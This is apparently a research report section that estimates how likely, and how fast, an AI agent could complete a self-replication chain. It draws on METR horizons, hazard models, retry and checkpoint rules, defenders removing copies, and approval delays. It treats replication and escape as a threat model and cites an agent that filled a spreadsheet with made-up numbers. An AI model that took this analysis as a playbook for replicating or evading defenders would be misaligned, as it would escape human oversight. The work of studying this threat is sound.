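Suppose an agent has a 4-hour horizon on every step of the example chain, which has four 2-hour steps. This horizon is between those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2 hours 42 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours). The agent's chance of completing the chain then works out to between 16% and 36%, depending on the formula and on whether the chain counts as one task or four.

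### Three formulas

The simplest formula comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It is a constant-hazard model, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each further human hour of a task. The chance of success is

p = 2^(−t/h)

where t and h are the task length and the 50% horizon, as before. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so each further horizon's worth of work halves the chance of success. The 8-hour chain is two horizons long, which gives 25%.

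This model has no slope to estimate, so its 80% horizon is always 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured shorter 80% horizons, between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. Ord judged that his curve fitted the early METR data about as well as the logistic curve, but he didn't formally compare them.

He also noticed that the model fits people badly. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper has 6.25%, because it halves the chance at each doubling of length when it should square it. The misfit is therefore larger than he thought.)

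Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change during a task. Written in terms of the horizon, it is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When the shape parameter κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans.

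Because of these estimates, Ord accepts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant-hazard model underestimates the chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon and overestimates it on shorter ones. But the data don't favour the Weibull curve over METR's logistic curve. Each was the better fit for seven of the language models that Hamilton compared. The two curves are nearly identical where the chance of success is between 20% and 80%, but they diverge for very short and very long tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's.

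A model's 50% and 80% horizons together determine the slope of its logistic curve. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, 5.4 times shorter than its 50% horizon. This gives a slope β of 0.82, or 0.57 per doubling of task length, which is the scale METR uses. That is close to the average of 0.6 that METR found across models.

With a 4-hour horizon, the formulas give:

| Formula | One 8-hour task | Four independent 2-hour steps |
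|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 25% | 25% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 27% | 23% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 35% | 16% |
| Logistic, β = 0.82 | 36% | 17% |

The slope is not known precisely. METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 9 to 80 minutes, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that slopes vary noisily from one model to the next. With the flatter slope of 0.6 estimated for Opus 4.6, the logistic results would be 40% and 13%. Horizons can also change when METR corrects its method, as in March 2026, when fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering the example's horizon by 20% would reduce the logistic results to 32% and 13%. Both changes are smaller than the gap between treating the chain as one task and treating it as four.

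### Why dividing the chain changes the answer

Under a constant hazard, each 2-hour step has a 71% chance of success, and four in a row have a 25% chance, the same as a single 8-hour task. Ord points out that this holds however the work is divided, because the chance of success depends only on the total time the work would take a human.

The logistic curve falls quickly at first and then flattens. In the example, it drops from 100% to 64% over the first 2 hours of task length, but only to 36% over the next 6. Multiplying the success rates of four 2-hour steps counts the steep part of the curve four times, which gives 17%, compared with 36% for a single 8-hour task. The Weibull curve has the same effect whenever κ is below 1.

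Whether to use the steep part four times depends on why the curve has this shape. Hamilton's explanation is that the risk of failure falls during a task. An agent might be most likely to fail while it is working out what the task requires. If so, an agent that has to understand a new task at each step goes through the risky period four times, and 17% is the better estimate. If it keeps its understanding from one step to the next, the chain is more like one task.

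The other explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task but much higher on some tasks than on others. The agent soon fails most of the hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks come mainly from the easy ones. The average curve flattens even though the hazard never falls within a task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and Zhao proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less.

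Under such a mixture, the two treatments of the chain correspond to different assumptions about the steps' hazards. If all four steps have the same hazard, completing them is equivalent to completing one 8-hour task, and the chance is 36%. If the hazard of each step is independent of the others, the chance is 17%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether an agent that finds one step easy will probably find the others easy too.

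Zhao looked for a falling risk in METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, using how often two runs both succeeded, but none of the main analyses showed one. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising risk, though this depends on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the pattern disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The apparent rise could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than its length in human hours. Zhao concludes that settling the question would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

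*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length directly, in a dataset of 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was geometric decay, where each added unit of length multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, as under a constant hazard. In the other eight, success dropped sharply past a threshold, with strong models staying near-perfect up to a critical length. The study compared only geometric, threshold and linear curves, so a slowly falling hazard could have looked constant. It also found that the kind of task affected the rate of decay almost as much as the model did. This fits the second explanation, that the hazard is roughly constant within a task but differs between tasks.

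### Where to divide the chain

The example chain divides fairly well into separate steps, because a new engineer could take over between them with little more than the previous step's output, such as a working machine or a set of model files. But some steps may still share a source of difficulty, since obtaining, deploying and verifying a model all involve similar command-line work, and an agent that is good at one is probably good at the others. Gaining resources may require quite different abilities. The true chance of completing the example chain is therefore probably between 17% and 36%, but horizon data alone can't narrow that range.

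Dividing the chain more finely would lower the estimate further. On the same logistic curve, the same work gives 11% as eight independent 1-hour steps and 4% as 32 independent quarter-hour steps. Very short steps also rely on the part of the curve that METR's test of Opus 4.6 found least trustworthy. It is better to divide a chain only where the work would really be handed off.

The steps may also have different horizons, as they did for Opus 4.6 at the end of the previous section: 3 hours for gaining resources and 12 hours for each of the other three steps. Dividing each step's length by its horizon and adding the results gives a total of 1.17 horizons. With this model's slope of 0.6, the chance of success is:

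| Treatment | Main horizons | 18-minute horizon for gaining resources |
|---|---|---|
| One task (logistic) | 48% | 23% |
| Constant hazard | 45% | 0.7% |
| Four independent steps (logistic) | 23% | 10% |

The formulas differ most when one step is far beyond the agent's horizon. An agent that can only use visual interfaces to gain resources would face a step almost seven times as long as its horizon. It would almost never complete that step under a constant hazard, but would have a 24% chance under the logistic curve. Measured success rates on the step would be much more useful here than any formula.

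### When success on one step predicts success on the next

Multiplying the success rates of the steps is correct only if success on one step says nothing about success on the next. The exact calculation uses the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded:

chance of the chain = P(step 1) × P(step 2 after step 1) × P(step 3 after steps 1 and 2) × …

In the example, each step has a 64% chance of success on its own. If success on the earlier steps raised the chance of each later one to 80%, the agent would complete the chain 33% of the time instead of 17%. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would complete the chain 64% of the time. However correlated the steps are, the chance of completing the chain can't exceed the chance of completing its hardest step.

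Zhao cites a result that suggests how strongly steps can be correlated in the extreme case where they are all the same task. Merlet Echavarría found that an agent's horizon is about 2.4 times shorter when it must pass the same task four times out of four. On the example's logistic curve, an agent would pass a 2-hour task four times in a row about 47% of the time. Replication steps differ from each other, so they are probably less correlated.

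An earlier step can also make later ones less likely to succeed. An agent might set up a machine well enough to move on but leave a fault that makes deployment fail two hours later. If such faults lowered each later step's chance of success from 64% to 50%, only 8% of attempts would complete the chain. Ord thought his model's good fit suggested that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones. In a sample of about 30 failed runs for each model, 12 of GPT-4's failures came from repeating actions that hadn't worked, compared with 2 for o1, a later OpenAI model.

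Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. If one model can't get past a step, another with a similar horizon may well get stuck there too.

### Why component tests are not enough

An evaluator might test each step separately and find that the agent passes all of them. This may not show that the agent can complete the chain, mainly because the steps may not be independent and the tests may not reproduce them as they occur in the chain. Bad luck in sampling is a smaller problem. If the steps were independent and the tests reproduced them accurately, ten passes out of ten on every step would give 95% confidence that the chain's success rate is at least 74%, however many steps it has.

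Component tests usually don't reproduce the conditions of a real attempt. Each test starts from a state that the evaluator has prepared, while in a real attempt the agent starts each step from whatever the previous one left behind. The agent also has to decide what to do next, keep track of earlier results and notice when something that looked finished was not. A test that specifies the step removes part of this work. The real chain can also be easier, because the agent may find a way round an obstacle that a component test requires it to overcome.

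In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview had a perfect score on the six longest separate tasks, but it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, estimated to take a human 20 hours, in only 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed all its attempts at five of the six tasks, and at the remaining one when AISI removed the limit on tokens, but it completed the simulated attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. Lower success rates are unsurprising because the attack is longer than the separate tasks, but nobody could have calculated the 60% or the 30% from those perfect scores.

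Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI has seen fast increases in self-replication capabilities. Higher scores on separate skills would make a complete replication more plausible, but measuring its success rate would still require a test that runs from start to finish.

### Checking the formulas against a 32-step task

The simulated attack is also a rare chance to check the formulas on a long chain. It has 32 steps, from first exploring a network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

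The predictions below use METR's software horizons, which are 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. They assume that both models have a slope of 0.6, that the 32 steps are equally long (37.5 minutes each), and that an attempt ends at the first failed step. The predictions for Mythos Preview are minimums because its horizon is a minimum.

| | Opus 4.6 completes | Opus 4.6 average steps | Mythos Preview completes | Mythos Preview average steps |
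|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task (logistic) | 42% | No prediction | 47% | No prediction |
| Constant hazard | 31% | 19 | 42% | 21 |
| 32 independent steps (logistic) | 0.7% | 6 | 1.4% | 7 |
| AISI's result | 0 of 10 | 16 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 22 (earlier version) |

Treating the attack as 32 independent steps works worst. It predicts that Opus 4.6 would get through about 6 steps, but the model averaged 16. By this calculation, Mythos Preview would need a horizon of about 140 hours to complete the attack 30% of the time.

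The constant-hazard model predicts average progress surprisingly well, but completions less well. Under a constant hazard, Opus 4.6 would need a half-life of about 9 hours to average 16 steps, and it would then finish about 22% of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 8%. For Mythos Preview, an average of 22 steps implies a completion rate of 46%, above the 3 in 10 that AISI first observed. Both gaps could be due to chance, or some of the later steps could be harder than the earlier ones.

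Opus 4.6's ten failed attempts are strong evidence about its ability on this network, but only weak evidence about whether the curve is right on average. If each attempt independently had the 42% chance of success given by the one-task prediction, all ten would fail only 0.4% of the time. But agents consistently pass some tasks of a given length and fail others, so this network may be a task that Opus 4.6 can't do.

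The results for Mythos Preview are consistent with both the one-task and constant-hazard predictions. Each version had only ten attempts, so the 95% intervals are wide, from 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. The rise from 3 completions to 6 could therefore be partly luck, although AISI found the newer version stronger on its other tests too.

AISI and METR also gave the models different token budgets. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens, the highest budget it had used at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and models were still making progress as they approached that limit. An attempt in AISI's test could therefore end because the agent ran out of tokens, which the formulas count as an ordinary failure.

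METR's horizons come mostly from software work, while AISI's task is a cyberattack. Lyptus Research measured a 3-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 on offensive security tasks. With that horizon, a constant hazard would predict a 1% chance of finishing and an average of 6 steps, which is consistent with the lack of completions but not with the 16 steps. The horizon may be too low for this test because Lyptus allowed only two million tokens, a fiftieth of what AISI allowed.

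The network was also an easier target than many real ones. It had no active defenders, the models started with access to it, and the test didn't penalise actions that would have set off security alerts. The completion rates are therefore probably too high for a replication step that someone is trying to prevent. They also come from a single task, so they aren't enough to determine which formula is best for replication. However, dividing the task into dozens of short steps and multiplying the results would have made both models look far less capable than they were, which is a reason not to use that method for a long chain.

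## Allowing for failed attempts and retries

An agent that completes the replication chain on only a quarter of its attempts can still replicate if it survives its failures and tries again. The work this takes depends on how soon the agent notices a failure and how much of the chain it must then repeat. For the example chain (8 human hours, a 4-hour horizon and a constant hazard), the average work per success could be anywhere from 9.6 to 32 human hours.

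### The number of attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, whatever happened before. Let N be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The agent always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails and is back where it started, with N attempts still to go on average:

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N

Solving for N gives 1/p, or four attempts in the example.

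The number of attempts varies widely around this average. The agent would succeed within three attempts 58% of the time, but about 6% of the time it would have no copy after ten. Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, study tasks that restart from scratch after each random failure. They prove that the total time approaches an exponential distribution as the chance of success per attempt falls towards zero. In that distribution, about 37% of waits are longer than the average and 5% are more than three times the average.

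### Four retry rules

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for long jobs on machines that crash. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) lists four ways to handle a failure: resume the job, restart it from the beginning, return to the last saved checkpoint, or replace it with a different job. Resuming makes sense when a crash leaves the work intact, but an agent usually fails because it made a mistake in the work itself, so it has to go back at least as far as the mistake.

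The most expensive case is an agent that learns of a failure only at the end of the chain and then restarts. Every attempt takes the full L human hours, so the expected work is L/p. Under a constant hazard λ = ln 2 / horizon, the chance of success is e^(−λL), which gives:

expected work = L × e^(λL)

*Energy-aware checkpointing of divisible tasks with soft or hard deadlines* (2013) derives the same expression for a computing task that a system repeats until it succeeds. In the example, the result is 8 × 4 = 32 hours.

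An agent that notices a failure at once wastes less work, even if it still has to restart the whole chain. An attempt is still going after t hours with probability e^(−λt), so its average length is the area under that curve from 0 to L, which is (1 − e^(−λL))/λ. Multiplying by the average number of attempts, e^(λL), gives:

expected work = (e^(λL) − 1)/λ

In the example, λ is 0.173 per human hour and the average attempt lasts 4.3 hours, so four attempts take a total of 17.3 hours. This is equivalent to three failed attempts of 3.1 hours each and a successful one of 8 hours.

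If the agent checks each step as it finishes and repeats only the step that failed, the same formulas apply to each step separately. A step of ℓ hours takes ℓ × e^(λℓ) hours on average, and there are L/ℓ steps. The example's four 2-hour steps together take 11.3 hours, or 9.6 if the agent also notices failures immediately.

| Retry rule | Expected human hours | 2-hour horizon | 4-hour horizon | 12-hour horizon |
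|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the chain, notice failure at the end | L × e^(λL) | 128 | 32 | 12.7 |
| Restart the chain, notice failure at once | (e^(λL) − 1)/λ | 43.3 | 17.3 | 10.2 |
| Repeat one step, notice failure at its end | L × e^(λℓ) | 16 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| Repeat one step, notice failure at once | (L/ℓ) × (e^(λℓ) − 1)/λ | 11.5 | 9.6 | 8.5 |

The retry rule can matter as much as the horizon. An agent with a 2-hour horizon that checks each step needs half as much work as an agent with a 4-hour horizon that discovers its failures at the end. The second agent would need a horizon of about 31 hours to cut its work from 32 hours to 9.6 without changing its retry rule. But the rule makes little difference once the horizon is longer than the chain, because most attempts succeed anyway.

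Checking saves work both by revealing failures sooner and by letting the agent keep finished steps. For work done in separate steps, Wang and Lu also give the expected number of steps as (1 − p)/(qp), where q is the chance of failure at each step. If the agent checked its work every two hours but restarted the whole chain after each failure, it would need 20.5 hours. Noticing failures sooner therefore saves 11.5 of the original 32 hours, and keeping finished steps saves another 9.2.

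Checking also makes the estimate less sensitive to the choice of success formula. On the logistic curve from the previous section, restarting the chain takes 22 hours if the chain counts as one task and 48 hours if it counts as four independent tasks. Repeating only the failed step takes 12.5 hours, close to the 11.3 hours under a constant hazard.

### What makes a check useful

The table assumes that checks take no time or resources and are never wrong. In practice, some failures produce an error message, but others stay hidden until someone looks for them. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) describes a scheme for handling hidden errors in long computations. The system verifies the work immediately before saving the last checkpoint in each cycle, so it always has a correct state to return to. An agent that saved its progress without testing it could keep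 returning to a faulty machine.

Checks also take work and can go wrong. Suppose each check takes half a human hour and is as likely to fail per hour as the rest of the work. Checking after each of the four steps would then bring the total to 15.4 hours instead of 11.3. Five or six evenly spaced checks would lower it slightly, to 15.1 hours, but sixteen would raise it to 19.

A check might also miss failures. If each check missed one failure in five, and the agent discovered the missed failures only at the end and had to restart, the example would take 14.4 hours, assuming the checks themselves took no time. Even fairly poor checks would save more than half of the 32 hours.

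### Repeating an attempt that cannot succeed

All these formulas assume that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, but repeated runs of the same task suggest otherwise. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs of a task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time.

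The pattern holds across METR's whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates from the fitted curve, the figure would have been about 60%. Even that expected figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

A simplified version of the GPT-5 result shows how this affects retries. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on a third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its first attempt at a random task has a 50% chance of success. If that attempt fails, the task is probably one of the impossible ones, so the second attempt has a 17% chance. After three failures, the next attempt has a 6% chance. The agent will never complete more than two thirds of the tasks, however often it tries.

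Zhao estimates the agreement between runs without sorting tasks into three groups. If a model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, two runs would both succeed as often as one run does. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the chance that two runs both succeed would be the square of the chance that one does. Zhao's median estimate for leading models in METR's newer data lies between these limits, with two runs both succeeding about as often as one run of a task 1.4 times as long.

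If the example chain is treated as a single task on the logistic curve, this estimate gives a 36% chance of success on the first attempt and a 10% chance on the second if the first has failed. Four attempts would produce at least one success 47% of the time, compared with 83% if the attempts were independent. These figures depend on Zhao's model and on assumptions that the data can't verify. With only the tasks that people had been timed on, the median across all eligible models implies a 15% chance on the second attempt, still well below 36%.

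Runs might also agree because METR launched them together on the same faulty infrastructure. If so, trying again later would help. Zhao found no clear sign that runs from the same batch agreed more than runs from different batches, although the test would probably have missed a small effect.

Using the average success rate in 1/p therefore underestimates the number of attempts needed. If half of all tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, the average success rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts. The true average is 5.6 attempts, because the hard tasks take ten each on average. If some tasks are impossible, the average is infinite, even if most agents succeed quickly. In the three-group example, agents with a possible task need only 1.5 attempts on average. Reporting the share of agents that ever succeed, and how long those agents take, is more informative than a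 single average for everyone.

GPT-5 might have completed some of the tasks it always failed in METR's tests if it had been given more attempts, since an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail six runs in a row 53% of the time. METR's runs were also independent, whereas a replicating agent could keep notes on what went wrong and try something else. Its retries might therefore succeed more often than METR's repeated runs, though an agent that misunderstood its first failure could also repeat it.

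### Changing the target or route

*Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) shows that the average total time to finish a job can be infinite even if every job can be finished. This happens when job lengths vary and very long jobs are at least as common as equally long periods without a failure. Suppose the lengths of replication chains followed an exponential distribution with an average of 8 human hours. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 4-hour horizon works for 5.8 hours on average before failing. If it restarted the same chain until it succeeded, the expected work would be infinite, because a few very long chains would take an enormous number of attempts.

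Saving progress doesn't necessarily solve this. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) gives the same condition for checkpointing, but with the time to the first checkpoint instead of the whole task's length. Checkpoints between steps therefore don't help if a single step is too long or impossible.

If the agent gave up each chain at its first failure and took a new one from the same distribution, the expected work would fall from infinity to 8 hours, because the agent would abandon most of the long chains and complete the short ones.

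Similarly, in the three-group example, an agent that moved to a new, unrelated task after every failure would need two attempts on average to succeed. It would need 2.6 if it tried each task up to twice before moving on, and 3.1 if it tried up to three times. A model of replication therefore has to specify when the agent gives up on a target as well as how often it succeeds.

These figures assume that finding a new target takes no time or effort and that the old target caused the failure. A different machine might help if the first one was faulty. But an agent that can't deploy a model on any machine would fail on every route, since every route in the replication chain includes deployment. Two routes to a copy probably have more obstacles in common than two unrelated METR tasks, so an estimate that treats the routes as independent will be too optimistic.

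The same dependence between attempts speeds up replication after the first success. In the three-group example, an agent that has completed a task once has an 83% chance of completing it again and needs 1.3 attempts on average to do so. Zhao's estimate gives almost the same chance, 82%, for the 8-hour chain. If later copies can repeat a route that has already worked, the first copy could take far longer than the ones after it. This is another reason to estimate the time to the first copy separately, though the speedup disappears if the route closes or the next target is very different.

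### What a failed attempt costs

Besides forcing an agent to repeat work, a failed attempt may use up money or computing power, alert defenders, or lead to the removal of the copy that made it. Crawley and Tanaka count a member as lost when it exhausts its computing budget, loses access to resources, or is detected or shut down. Estimates should include delays to surviving copies in replication time and count copies that stop running in the loss rate.

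| Effect of a failed attempt | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats work or repairs damage | Replication time |
| The agent has to earn back what it spent | Replication time |
| The agent can no longer pay to keep running | Loss rate |
| Defenders remove the copy that tried | Loss rate |
| Defenders make later attempts harder | Chance of success, and so replication time |
| Defenders find other copies | Loss rate |

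The money spent on failed attempts can easily delay replication more than the repeated work does. In the earlier example, an agent needed 35 days to save $1,680 for a new copy. If every attempt used the whole sum and one in four succeeded, the agent would have to save it four times on average, which would take 140 days.

If defenders learn from each failure, the chance of success falls and the expected number of attempts is no longer 1/p. An agent that started with a 25% chance and saw it halve after every failure would have only a 42% chance of ever succeeding. The average wait would again be infinite unless the agent could move to a target whose defenders hadn't been alerted.

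The loss of the copy that tried is easy to count wrongly. Suppose an attempt has a 25% chance of success and each failure carries a 20% risk that defenders remove the copy. The chance that a copy succeeds before its removal is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

where d is the risk of removal after a failure. This gives 62.5%. The copies that do succeed need only 2.5 attempts on average, compared with four when there is no removal. Anyone who timed only the successful copies would conclude that removing copies had made replication faster, when it had only cut short the long series of failures. A model should keep the four attempts in replication time and count the removals as losses.

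In Crawley and Tanaka's model, if 75% of attempts fail and 20% of those failures lead to removal, 15% of members would be lost during one attempt, before any other losses. The population would still grow if each success added one copy, because 25% of members would add a copy in the same period. It would shrink if more than a third of failures led to removal.

These losses behave differently from those that happen whether or not a copy is trying to replicate. If defenders find a fixed share of copies each day, agents that work twice as fast lose about half as many copies per attempt, but working faster doesn't reduce losses per attempt when the attempts themselves expose the copies. Failures can also expose copies that weren't involved, for example if defenders learn to recognise software that the copies share. Crawley and Tanaka's basic model doesn't include this, because it keeps the share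 of copies lost constant as the population grows, but they suggest letting that share rise with population size to allow for increased detection.

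## Converting human hours to clock time, with serial and parallel steps

Retries give the expected work in human hours. For steps that an agent does one after another, the conversion to clock time is:

clock time = human hours / agent speed + machine time + waiting on others

Agent speed is the number of human hours of work an agent completes per hour of running. Machine time covers steps such as file transfers and start-up, which a more capable agent can't shorten by working better. Waiting on others covers payments, approvals and replies. At a speed of 4, an agent that makes no mistakes finishes the example chain's 8 human hours of work in 2 hours. If machine time adds 1 hour and nobody keeps the agent waiting, the attempt takes 3 hours.

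### How fast agents work compared with people

METR's rule of thumb that agents are "several times faster" than people is too vague for this formula. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave the same 16 computer tasks, including data analysis, engineering, writing and design, to 48 freelancers and four agent set-ups. Where both a person and an agent succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time. They therefore needed only 11.7% of the human time, which gives a speed of about 8.5. The paper reports this as "88.3% faster", which could be mistaken for a speed of just under 2.

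That is probably too high for replication. The freelancers often did more than the task required, such as polishing a document's format or making a web page work on phones, and a replicating agent can skip such extras. The agents also avoided work they are slow at by writing programs for nearly everything, even design, where people mostly clicked and typed. An agent that has to use a website may not be able to do this.

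Even one slow step can make the whole chain take much longer. Suppose an agent does three of the example's four 2-hour steps at four times human speed, but the other step requires gaining resources through websites, which it does at half of human speed, roughly as in *ClawBench*. The three fast steps take 1.5 hours and the website step takes 4, so the agent works for 5.5 hours instead of 2.

The agent's speed must also be measured against the same kind of worker as the human hours. The freelancers were new to their tasks, like METR's contractors, so a speed based on them fits METR's scale. Compared with insiders who are 5 to 18 times faster, the same agent would work at only 0.5 to 1.7 times human speed, so dividing an insider's hours by 8.5 would make replication look far too fast.

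More recent measurements have no human times for comparison, but they show how much running time depends on the model and its software. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran 222 tasks without a time limit. The median run took 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier post from the same project, *your agents are not time aware*, describes experiments in which agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, although their programs passed similar shares of the tests (65.1% and 60.5%).

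Longer runs sometimes bring better results. On the same kind of task, Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, while Sol usually stopped after about half an hour and scored 82%. The success rate and running time in an estimate should come from the same set-up, since combining Opus 5's success rate with Sol's running time would describe an agent that doesn't exist. But extra time often doesn't improve results. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work for typically 16 times as long, it ran about 12 times longer and improved its score on only 23% of tasks.

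A copy can also be slower than its parent even if it has the same weights. In the tests that compared Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5, the models spent over 80% of the time thinking and generating text rather than waiting for tools. At 80%, a copy whose hardware generates text half as fast would take 1.8 times as long per run. Run time also depends on the agent software. Fable's runs took a median of 1.7 times as long in OpenAI's Codex software as in Anthropic's Claude Code, and it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

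In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled person would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times. These ratios look plausible, but they are not conclusive, because Sol's forecasts of its own running time were typically about three times too high. Four times human speed is a reasonable central value for command-line work, with 8.5 times as a fast case, but neither figure was measured on replication tasks.

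### How long failed attempts last

In the example, three quarters of attempts fail, so how long failures take matters more than how long successes take. Wang and colleagues found almost the same time saving over all runs (88.6%) as over the tasks that both people and agents completed. But some failures may have been quick because the agent skipped the difficult part. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with made-up numbers.

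Studies of programming agents usually measure the length of a run in steps instead of minutes. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 software repair tasks, and reports that every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%.

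Most of this difference could arise because agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps even when the agent succeeds. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs of the same task, the failed runs were 10% shorter, with 39.6 steps against 44 for the successful ones. This comparison is closer to replication, where the agent repeats one fixed job, but it compares different agents on each task, and the stronger ones may work more thoroughly.

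In a small set of repeated runs, however, the failed runs took longer. *CoEvolve* (2026), a study of AI systems that control humanoid robots, reports five runs of the same basic task with a GPT model. All five averaged 254.7 minutes and the three successful ones averaged 142.4, so the two failed runs must have averaged about 423 minutes, or three times as long as the successful ones. Five runs with robots are weak evidence about software, but they show that an agent can spend hours trying to recover from a problem.

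Suppose a successful attempt at the example chain takes 2 hours of agent time and the agent succeeds on its fourth attempt. The total is 8 hours if failures last as long as successes, 7.4 hours if they are 10% shorter, and 20 hours if they last three times as long. Equal lengths still seem the best assumption without better data, but limiting how long each attempt can run would make the estimate much safer.

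### Machine time and waiting

The time to transfer a model's weights depends on the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the bits used to store each one and the speed of the connection:

transfer time = parameters × bits per parameter / bits per second

A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 54 gigabytes, which takes about 7 minutes to transfer over a connection of 1 gigabit a second. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 1,000 gigabytes, which takes about 2.2 hours at the same speed.

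| Model | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits | 72 minutes | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

These are minimum times because they assume the connection runs at full speed throughout. The slowest part of the route sets the speed, so a fast connection at the receiving end doesn't help if the sender's is slow. After the transfer, the new machine still has to load the weights into memory and start the software. A copy that uses someone else's model access avoids nearly all of this delay.

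Waits for other people or companies are harder to estimate. A supplier might approve an order automatically in seconds or hold it until an employee reviews it on Monday. The average wait can also be very different from the typical one. If nine in ten orders go through immediately and one in ten waits two days for a review, the average wait is 4.8 hours.

The number of outside requests is a better basis for estimating these waits than the human hours of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the agent changed something outside its own workspace only twice. Similarly, a chain could contain a lot of work but only one approval, or little work and several approvals in a row. If the agent has to earn money, the time it takes to save also counts as a wait. In the earlier example, saving for one copy took 35 days, so doubling the speed of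 the technical work would make almost no difference to the total time.

### Why faster agents reach a floor

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that stays the same, and k is the factor by which the rest gets faster. As k grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s but never exceeds it.

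In the example, a person would need 8 hours of work and 1 hour of machine time, or 9 hours altogether. The machine's share is one ninth, so no agent can complete the chain more than nine times faster than the person. At a speed of 4, the overall speed-up is only 3. Adding a one-day approval to the chain almost eliminates the benefit of a faster agent:

| Agent speed | With 1 hour of machine time | With a 24-hour approval as well |
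|---|---|---|
| 1 (human speed) | 9 hours | 33 hours |
| 4 | 3 hours | 27 hours |
| 8.5 | 1.9 hours | 25.9 hours |
| 100 | 1.1 hours | 25.1 hours |

Raising the speed from 4 to 100 makes the chain almost three times faster without the approval, but saves only 7% of the time when the approval is required. Defenders could therefore slow replication more reliably by adding a day's delay to a step that every copy needs than by making the technical work a little harder, as long as agents can't find a way around that step.

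In an example from Wang and colleagues, one slow step limited a whole task. Their Manus agent got stuck finding the files for a data analysis task. When a person found the files and the agent did the rest, the task took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone, a speed-up of about 3.2-fold. A step that takes the person a fifth of the total time can reduce an 8.5-fold speed-up to about that level.

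The same limit applies to the agent's own running time. If an agent spends 80% of a run generating text and 20% waiting for tools, instant text generation would make the run only five times faster.

### Clock time for the four retry rules

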